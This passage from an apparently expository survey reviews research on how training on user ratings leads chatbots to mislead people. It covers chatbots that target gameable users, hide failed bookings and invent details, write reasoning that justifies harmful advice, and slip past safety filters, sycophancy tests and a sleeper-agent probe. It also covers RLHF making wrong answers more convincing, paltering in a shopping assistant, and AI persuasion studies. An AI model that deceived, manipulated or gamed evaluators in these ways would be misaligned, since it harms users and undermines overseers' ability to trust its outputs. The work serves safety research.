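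Two versions had no profile, so the only clues were in the opening message. The chatbot learned even faster than with the profiles when these clues were fairly obvious. With subtle clues, it struggled to distinguish users based on a single message but had no trouble in conversations of two exchanges.

In the last version, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the chatbot could only tell who was gameable from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. When the chatbot can't reliably tell the groups apart, it also harms people who never rewarded harmful behavior. The researchers expect these rates to change with the share of gameable users, which is consistent with the calculation above. They didn't report results for this version with only 2% of users gameable, which would have been a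 much harder test.

In security research, a *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The term usually implies that an attacker planted the behaviour. Here the trigger is a type of person, and no attacker was involved. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could accidentally create such a trigger if their feedback taught a chatbot to behave in a certain way whenever it saw their profile.

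### Adding safety data

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using human preferences from hh-rlhf and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm fell slightly in some settings but remained a problem even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The same separation between prompts is a likely explanation. The safety examples contain no user profiles or failed bookings, so a model can learn to answer them well and still learn to answer a gullible therapy patient badly. If so, safety data would help more if it included the same profiles and situations as the ratings, but the researchers did not test that.

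### Filtering the conversations

The other approach seemed more promising because an outsider can easily see that a chatbot shouldn't recommend heroin, whatever rating the user gave. Before each update, GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations and removed those it judged harmful.

The researchers tried several forms of veto. One used a simple question about harm, and another used a long list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2, roughly the level of harm in the untrained chatbot's therapy conversations. A fourth put vetoed conversations among the thumbs-down examples, so that training actively discouraged them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version clearly did best, and the benefits of the more promising versions did not add up when the researchers combined them.

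In therapy talk and political questions, the chatbot became harmful even though the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that passed, where slightly indulgent replies earned better ratings than replies that weren't indulgent, to replies indulgent enough for the filter to reject. Because the filter only deleted conversations, it gave the chatbot no signal that it had gone too far.

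Here, rewarding a mild form of the behaviour was enough to produce the severe one, so removing every rewarded instance of the severe form may not prevent it. The blog post concludes that a safe dataset may need to exclude harmful examples and also avoid consistently preferring the slightly worse of two acceptable replies, which is much harder to check.

In booking help and advice, the filter failed to detect the behaviour that emerged, though it did stop the chatbot from claiming false bookings. In one case, the ticket system failed when a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles might be tiring. After ordinary training, the chatbot hid the error and invented ticket details. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass, without mentioning the error. A user talked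 out of going this way may never notice anything wrong, whereas they would discover a false booking at the door.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole. Users still give higher ratings when they don't hear about the error, so when a developer blocks one way of hiding it, training favours another. An audience member asked whether one could train a model to recognise gameable users and leave them out of the training data. Carroll thought the chatbot might already contain the necessary information, but said he would have to think about it more. Leaving out gameable users would not help with bookings, because no user could see the error.

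The filter was more useful for checking the trained chatbot's finished replies, where it blocked most harmful conversations in the therapy and politics settings. A developer could use it that way, but the released model would constantly produce replies that the filter has to catch. The filter would do little against the subtler replies in the other two settings.

### Tests that missed the change

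Williams and colleagues also checked whether standard tests would have alerted a developer. They used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. One measures how far a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes warmer when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A third test, RealToxicityPrompts, measures how offensive a model's completions of unfinished sentences are.

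Scores rose a little for the chatbots trained on political questions and on therapy conversations with only gameable users. They stayed about the same for the chatbot that targeted a minority of users and for the one that lied about bookings. In the advice setting, sycophancy scores fell while harmful behaviour increased. The therapy chatbot's test scores improved a lot when safety data was added to its training, yet it still encouraged harmful habits. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

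The tests probably missed the harmful habits because they didn't cover the situations that brought them out. The quiz questions weren't about whether someone should go back to gambling, and none of the test prompts came with a profile of a gullible user. It seems less likely that the habits were too narrow to show up anywhere else, because they did sometimes spread. The chatbot trained to give advice also lied about bookings, a setting that wasn't part of its training.

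Sampling real conversations at random would be better, but not by much. If the chatbot is harmful to 2% of users and the developer reads 100 conversations, there is a 13% chance that none of them is harmful. Two bad replies in 100 might also look like ordinary mistakes. The developer can't detect the problem from the average rating either, since it goes up.

A reader of the blog post asked whether the same tests would reveal the problem if they included the gameable users' profiles. One person guessed in reply that scores would become much worse. According to a reply to a related question, testing with every user's stored profile would be affordable and would probably catch some of the harm, but not all.

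A more direct check would be to send the same message with different profiles, as with the two Mateos, and compare the replies. But testers would have to vary the right trait. In the favourite-colour experiment, a tester who varied only age, sex and gullibility would have missed the effect. Testers could avoid guessing by comparing each reply with the one the chatbot gives when it sees no profile, but this would also flag harmless personalisation.

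### Reasoning that justified the reward

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it. Williams and colleagues took a chatbot trained on simulated therapy conversations, in which 10% of the users were gameable, and asked it to plan each reply in a scratchpad hidden from the user. The chatbot had not used a scratchpad during training, so it had never been rewarded or punished for what it wrote there.

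One simulated user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was so exhausted that he feared losing his job. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot's scratchpad contained a plan to support his drug use, avoid mentioning the consequences and keep him coming back to therapy. The stated purpose was to help him feel worthy and hopeful. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the plan was to remind him of the dangers and help him get through the week without the drug.

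The scratchpads almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. To make that justification as hard as possible, the researchers wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user painfully. Most replies still recommended it, and one scratchpad contained the line "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Only one of 20 attempts ended in a refusal, and this was the only time in the whole analysis that reasoning before answering led the chatbot to change its advice. Yet when the researchers asked the same chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no.

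The paper calls this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do. It suggests that the chatbot may have learned to believe, in some sense, the justifications that worked on users. A simpler account is that training made the chatbot likely to give the advice, and it then wrote the kind of reasoning that normally comes before such advice.

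In rare cases, the chatbot wrote in its scratchpad about exploiting the user, without claiming that this would benefit them. These passages are weak evidence of strategy. The instructions told the chatbot to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it reached the root of its motivation, which almost requires a dramatic answer. Milder instructions had produced only vague reasoning. The profile also described the user as dependent on the chatbot, so when the chatbot mentioned dependence, it may only have been repeating the prompt. Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer.

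The same problem affects an apparent confession by the chatbot, which had urged a woman to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. The researchers, posing as an outside observer, pointed out that it gave the opposite advice to people with slightly different traits. The chatbot agreed that it had tailored its replies to her traits and defended doing so, but a sycophantic chatbot might well agree with any accusation put to it so plainly.

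A developer who monitored the chatbots' reasoning for malicious intentions would have found few, because the stated intentions were kind. Checking the plans would have worked better. In Pedro's case, the chatbot openly proposed in its scratchpad to leave out the drug's harms, and in booking help it wrote that mentioning the error was "not helpful".

### How much depends on the simulation

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the result into them. They decided which users were gameable, told the rating model what such users like, and gave those users profiles that distinguished them from the others. Carroll said in questions after his talk that the team had set this up itself. A chatbot that learns to encourage drug use in users who reward it has only done what training is supposed to do.

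This is a fair objection to any claim about how common such behaviour is. The experiments contain no evidence that a real person in therapy would give such advice a thumbs-up, or that 2% would. But the researchers didn't specify the false bookings or the remarks about subtitles, and they had no guarantee that random sampling would find harmful replies in a safety-trained model or that the filters would fail as they did. The experiments provide good evidence of what training does once some ratings reward harm.

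Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. Real users may reward validation, as some preference data suggests. They may rate the chatbot before the consequences appear, or fail to see what it did. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. If training targets even a small group, it doesn't matter that most people would rate sensibly.

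The reply works best for booking help. Nobody can see from inside the chat that a booking has failed, so a false confirmation would please almost any user for a while. The setup is unrealistic mainly because every booking failed. In practice most would succeed, but training could still reward lying about the ones that didn't.

It is less convincing for therapy talk, where the minority has to exist, rate in the assumed way and be recognisable. The last condition is hard to meet when the group is small, as the calculation with imperfect cues shows. Real profiles may well contain strong cues, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, but a simulation in which Claude wrote the cues can't show how strong the real ones are.

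Real ratings are also much scarcer. In the simulation, one conversation in eight received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, far more than the share of messages that received a heart in Meta's chatbot. A company with many users could still collect many ratings, but it is unclear whether enough of them would come from a small group of vulnerable people.

The researchers cite Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading human evaluators as evidence from real people. They also argue that gaming should be easier with users than with annotators, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. That is plausible, but it also means that an experiment with annotators can't test whether a chatbot targets particular people.

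Han and colleagues' trial at Meta was a more realistic test because it trained on real users' heart reactions, and its side effects were much less serious than recommending heroin. However, the training also rewarded safety, and the trial reported averages across users. A chatbot that treated 98% of people well and 2% badly could have produced much the same averages.

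## A disputed experiment on misleading human evaluators

Wen and colleagues used 45 human evaluators to test whether training on ratings produces answers that fool real people, which experiments with simulated users can't show. They reported at ICLR in 2025 that RLHF made a model's wrong answers much more convincing while its accuracy barely changed. Other researchers later went through the code and found that the model had little chance of learning to be accurate in the reading half of the experiment.

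### Reading questions and programs

In the reading task, the model gets a question about a story, along with two possible answers, and has to choose one and argue for it. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on this task twice, using a different reward model each time. They trained the general reward model on the public's votes in Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question.

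In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model writes a program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct only if it passes every official test, of which there are 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they based a substitute on a pilot study in which evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The substitute gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

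People made all the final judgements. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

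| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase.

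In one setting, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the scoring counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

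Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, $R^*$, and had people evaluate them on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose far less than they had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made wrong answers more convincing.

### What the misleading answers looked like

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and the later ones were more plausible. In one case the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with statistics on their economic benefits, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, the model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF it defended one answer throughout, and the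 flaws in its reasoning were harder to spot.

Before RLHF, incorrect programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests and the one written before it passed 58.3%, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's tests. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators struggled to find the mistake by reading and had to rely on tests. They contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

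Selection alone can explain all of this. A policy rewarded when its programs pass two easy tests will write programs that also pass other easy tests, without modeling who will write those tests.

### A probe that missed it

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that an overlapping group had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. To build the probe, they asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and compared its activity when it answered yes with its activity when it answered no. The difference gave them a pattern to look for in other outputs. The probe ranked a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

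Wen and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. Even then, the network did hardly better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. They concluded that deception planted by researchers is a poor test for methods meant to catch misleading behaviour that arises on its own.

This is a sensible warning, but the failed probe doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The sleeper agent's flawed code depends on a trigger, so its internal activity is likely to differ when the trigger is present. A small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal representation of the error, which would leave a probe nothing to detect, however much the program misleads human readers.

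### What the code contained

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) questioned whether the training was as ordinary as Wen and colleagues had described. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings, so he did not dismiss the risk. The three had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' work, and at first they reproduced the simulated part of one reading experiment. The reward model's score rose during training, while accuracy fell slightly.

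Then they noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time, which is roughly the accuracy Wen and colleagues had reported.

Chandna and colleagues found two likely reasons in the code. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded right but could not check it. The policy did receive the story, but the code cut the text off at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the questions could not be settled.

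So on most questions the policy had to guess, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. The policy could then raise its score only by making its arguments more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment. They gave both models the full story, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. They found no sign of reward hacking, in which the score rises while accuracy falls.

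The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit could have favoured dense code, which would help explain why evaluators found the programs hard to read.

### Limits of the repair

The re-examination covers only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which wasn't given the story either and probably has the same weakness. They also didn't retrain the programming model, but in their original December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text accounted for most of the effect there.

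They also changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they ran the new model and new instructions with the story withheld and shortened as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had already disappeared. This doesn't fit their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The switch to Llama 3.1 or the new instructions must have played a part, but they didn't test which. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget was tight.

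The repaired grader also had more information than most human raters. It received the whole story every time, along with instructions that identified which quotations actually appeared in it. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 15 minutes to read an average story, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes.

Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues ran no new human study. They measured how often the model was right, whereas Wen and colleagues' most striking result concerns how often people believe the model when it is wrong. The repaired model still got 28% of the questions wrong. Nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were, and they could have become more convincing even though there were fewer of them.

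Even then, fewer people might be misled overall. If evaluators accepted wrong answers at the same rates as in the original experiment, 46.7% before the repaired training and 70.2% after it, the wrong answers they accepted would fall from 24% to 20% of all answers, because the model would make far fewer mistakes.

### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong post, Wen and colleagues say they built the reward models' flaws into the experiment on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. They describe the work as a *model organism*, a system in which researchers deliberately create a problem so they can study it. They still consider the deception unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They point out that a reward can be exploitable even if nobody meant to produce misbehaviour.

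They also defend the set-up as realistic. Popular training software often shortens texts, and although the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long ones, many others may not be able to. They withheld the story from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long article either. Earlier experiments on supervising AI had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text.

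Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. A table in the paper's appendix lists what each model received, and the story is not on the list, so their further objection that the paper never mentions the missing information isn't quite right. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission and presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

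The defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. A reward model that can't check the facts is a fair imitation of a rushed annotator, although a real annotator could at least skim the story. Hiding most of the story from the policy doesn't imitate any part of human supervision. It removes the policy's honest way of earning a better score, and a company training a model to answer questions about documents would try hard to preserve that. Other companies may well make the same mistake, as Wen and colleagues suggest, but then the result is a warning about faulty training and weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

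### Having an incentive and acting on it

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in real products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how far ordinary RLHF, with ratings from annotators, leads models to act on the incentive.

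Whether training for approval teaches a model to mislead raters depends on what else the model could do to earn a high score. If raters like both true answers and convincing ones, a model can raise its score by becoming more accurate or more persuasive. In the original reading experiment, accuracy barely counted toward the score, so the result can't show which of these a model would learn when both are available. In the repaired version, accuracy improved a great deal.

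The programming result is more convincing. The model saw the full description of most problems and could have learned to solve them properly. The grader could also catch some wrong programs, since any program that fails an easy test is wrong. Even so, accuracy hardly improved, and people accepted many more of the wrong programs. However, the reward came from two official tests, not human ratings, so this is evidence about graders who check only the easy cases, as the evaluators in the pilot study did. Rerunning the training with complete problem descriptions and a higher length limit would show how much of the effect remains.

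### What a grader that can't check the truth teaches

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and, independently, half come with a persuasive argument. A grader that can't check the facts gives one point for persuasiveness and nothing for being right. RLHF multiplies the probability of a response with reward $r$ by $e^{\beta r}$, so at an optimisation pressure of $\beta=2$, the share of persuasive answers rises from 50% to 88%, while the share of right answers stays at 50%. Answers that are both wrong and persuasive go from 25% of the total to 44%.

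If the grader can check the facts and also gives a point for being right, 88% of the answers are right after training, and only 10% are wrong and persuasive. But of the answers that are still wrong, 88% are persuasive, the same proportion as with the grader that couldn't check. Checking makes mistakes rarer but no easier to spot, so better accuracy in the repaired experiment doesn't show whether people would catch the remaining errors.

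A grader may be unable to check an answer even if no one has made a programming mistake. A patient usually can't check a diagnosis, and a manager may not be able to check a legal argument. If their approval is the only reward, a flawed answer earns as much as a sound one that is equally convincing.

### A shopping assistant that knew the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bullshit* that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech made without regard for whether it is true. The models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, in which a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, such as a television's resolution, but the customer can't. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer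 and compared pairs of conversations by how satisfied it was with the service.

Training made a small Llama 3 model more likely to claim that a product had the feature the customer wanted. The rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table left it unspecified. A Llama 2 model changed in much the same way. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

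A second AI model checked the responses for four kinds of misleading language, and all four became more common. The largest increase was in *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. The drop in score associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards.

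These labels are somewhat subjective. Liang and colleagues asked people to identify the same kinds of language, and those people agreed with each other only slightly, although the AI judge matched the majority in 70–90% of cases. The false claims about features are firmer evidence because they can be checked against the table.

The researchers also asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to an answer to measure what it believed. Their "Bullshit Index" is $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to customers. The index is 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs, and 0 if they always match the beliefs or always contradict them, so it measures indifference rather than lying. It rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude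 that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

The rater in this experiment can't see the facts, which is one of the weaknesses Chandna and colleagues found in the reading task. But the chatbot can see them, except for the features left unspecified, so ignorance can't explain why it claimed that a product had a feature listed as missing.

| Training | What the policy could see | What the grader could check | Result |
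|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Too little of the story for most questions | Only how the argument sounded | Accuracy flat, wrong answers more convincing |
| Chandna and colleagues, repaired | The whole story | The argument against the story | Accuracy 49% → 72%, no human evaluators |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | The full problem in about two-thirds of cases | Two easy tests | Accuracy almost flat, wrong programs more convincing |
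| Liang and colleagues, shopping | All listed features | Only how the conversation went | False claims about missing features 12% → 68% |

The hidden table is also a more realistic obstacle than the missing story. It is openly part of the design, and real customers often have to rely on a seller's description until the product arrives. The weak point is the rater, a language model playing a customer, which may accept claims more readily than a real customer would. Liang and colleagues call the training RLHF, but it used no human ratings.

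*RLHS* also reports a study with human participants, 100 of whom chatted with an assistant trained in this way. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average straight after deciding what to buy. Once the buyers among them learned whether their product had the required feature, the average fell to 2.65. Their purchases scored −0.16 on average, worse than buying nothing, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%. Real people, like the simulated customer, gave good ratings to advice they later regretted. However, the study had no group using the model from before training, so it can't show how much worse training made the advice.

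## Language models trained to change people's beliefs

Training for approval rewards a model for changing someone's beliefs only if doing so raises the rating. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made belief change itself the target in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

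A model's effect is the difference in average final agreement between people who talked to it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points. Conversations with a model had a 41–52% larger effect than a 200-word message written by the same model.

### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

The researchers trained for persuasion in two ways. They fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. They also trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much the person's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to move their opinion most.

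This predictor is a behaviour model used as a reward model. It did not change the persuading model, so the method is best-of-$N$ selection. The optimisation pressure is light, because picking the best of 12 replies can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely.

| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | Rises, if later training is the same |
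| Imitating persuasive dialogues, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Reward model picks replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model picks replies, companies' finished models | +0.6 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |

Adding the reward model raised a small Llama model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for finished models such as GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

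OpenAI's update to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness by more than 3.2 points, the gain that the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training, so the comparison doesn't show whether approval signals contributed.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The most effective told it to present a lot of facts and evidence. Two prompts based on psychological research did worse than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values, and the other was deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

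Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to change opinions more, by about 0.3 points per claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts prompt, compared with fewer than ten with the other prompts. Its claims were 62% accurate with the facts prompt and 78% accurate with the others, so a conversation using the facts prompt contained roughly nine or ten false claims instead of two.

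Falsehood itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up facts, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more false claims did not predict a larger effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so much material.

The number of claims explains much less of the reward model's gain. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to the reward model, but most of the gain probably came from something else the reward model had learned about which replies persuade people, which the study doesn't identify.

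The reward model also could not choose between strategies, because all the candidates for a given reply followed the same prompt. The finding that facts are the most persuasive is therefore mainly about instructions that researchers wrote. It does not show which tactics a system would find if it could search freely for whatever changes minds.

### Language models against human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading. Quiz takers answered ten questions for money while chatting with a persuader. On each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

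When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Most of the difference came from wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35.4% when humans did. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, but accuracy fell to 55.1% on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed it less afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People can evidently learn to distrust an AI persuader when they know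 enough to recognize that it is wrong.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set a harder test with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 to 6.0 points further, depending on which experiments the researchers pooled. They beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

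The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. A gap of 4.1 points remained. It disappeared when the researchers instead limited the AI to the debaters' typical message length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. This cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The slower AI still had roughly 70% of its original effect, which suggests that the first dozen claims produced most of it. But the limits also changed the length and pace of the messages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the claims.

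Liu and colleagues attributed Claude's advantage to something different, its confident wording. Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", and conversations with more of these words persuaded more people. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a short exchange about a quiz question, but it can't be the general reason why language models persuade.

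### Ten months later, and on newer models

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, they contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

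In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Using facts may not be the most persuasive strategy for every newer model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on two American political issues with 19,145 participants. Reusing the facts prompt from the 2025 study slightly increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but almost halved that of GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11.

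Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate how prominently each conversation featured sources and numbers. These ratings were unrelated to how far opinions moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, were most strongly associated with opinion change, although a model may suggest a petition because the person already seems receptive. The ratings of sources and numbers measure prominence rather than the number of claims, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result. But they make it harder to conclude that AI persuasion generally depends on the number of facts.

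### Whether a flood of claims counts as mind-hacking

A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes contains a new claim every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Participants in the 2026 experiments barely noticed which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of false claims correlated only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

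These results count against one version of the hypothesis, in which a system persuades people by finding each person's psychological weak spots. The prompts that focused on listeners' values and feelings did worse, and personal data added little. Much of what worked was also legitimate, since giving people relevant facts is rational persuasion and 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate.

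The argument for mind-hacking requires only that human judgement have some weakness a system can exploit for reward, and people's inability to check many claims at once is one. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, training a model to change beliefs doesn't discourage it from making false claims. Training for approval has the same problem when the grader can't check facts.

How much the listeners' reasoning was at fault depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add some weight, that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last of these is the clearest example of a bias. But even someone who weighs each claim sensibly can be misled if the model mentions only the facts that favour its side, much as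 the adversary in the two-option game decided which rewards a player would see.

One could test the third explanation by having a model restate five facts as 25 claims. If listeners respond only to the number of claims, the restated version should persuade them about as well as 25 separate facts.

Persuasion experiments have also mostly examined models' use of information rather than manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not track how often models used manipulative cues, or whether those cues were associated with changes in belief. A reward model could have given higher scores to messages that used guilt or flattery, and the studies would not have measured it.

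### The dispute over personalisation

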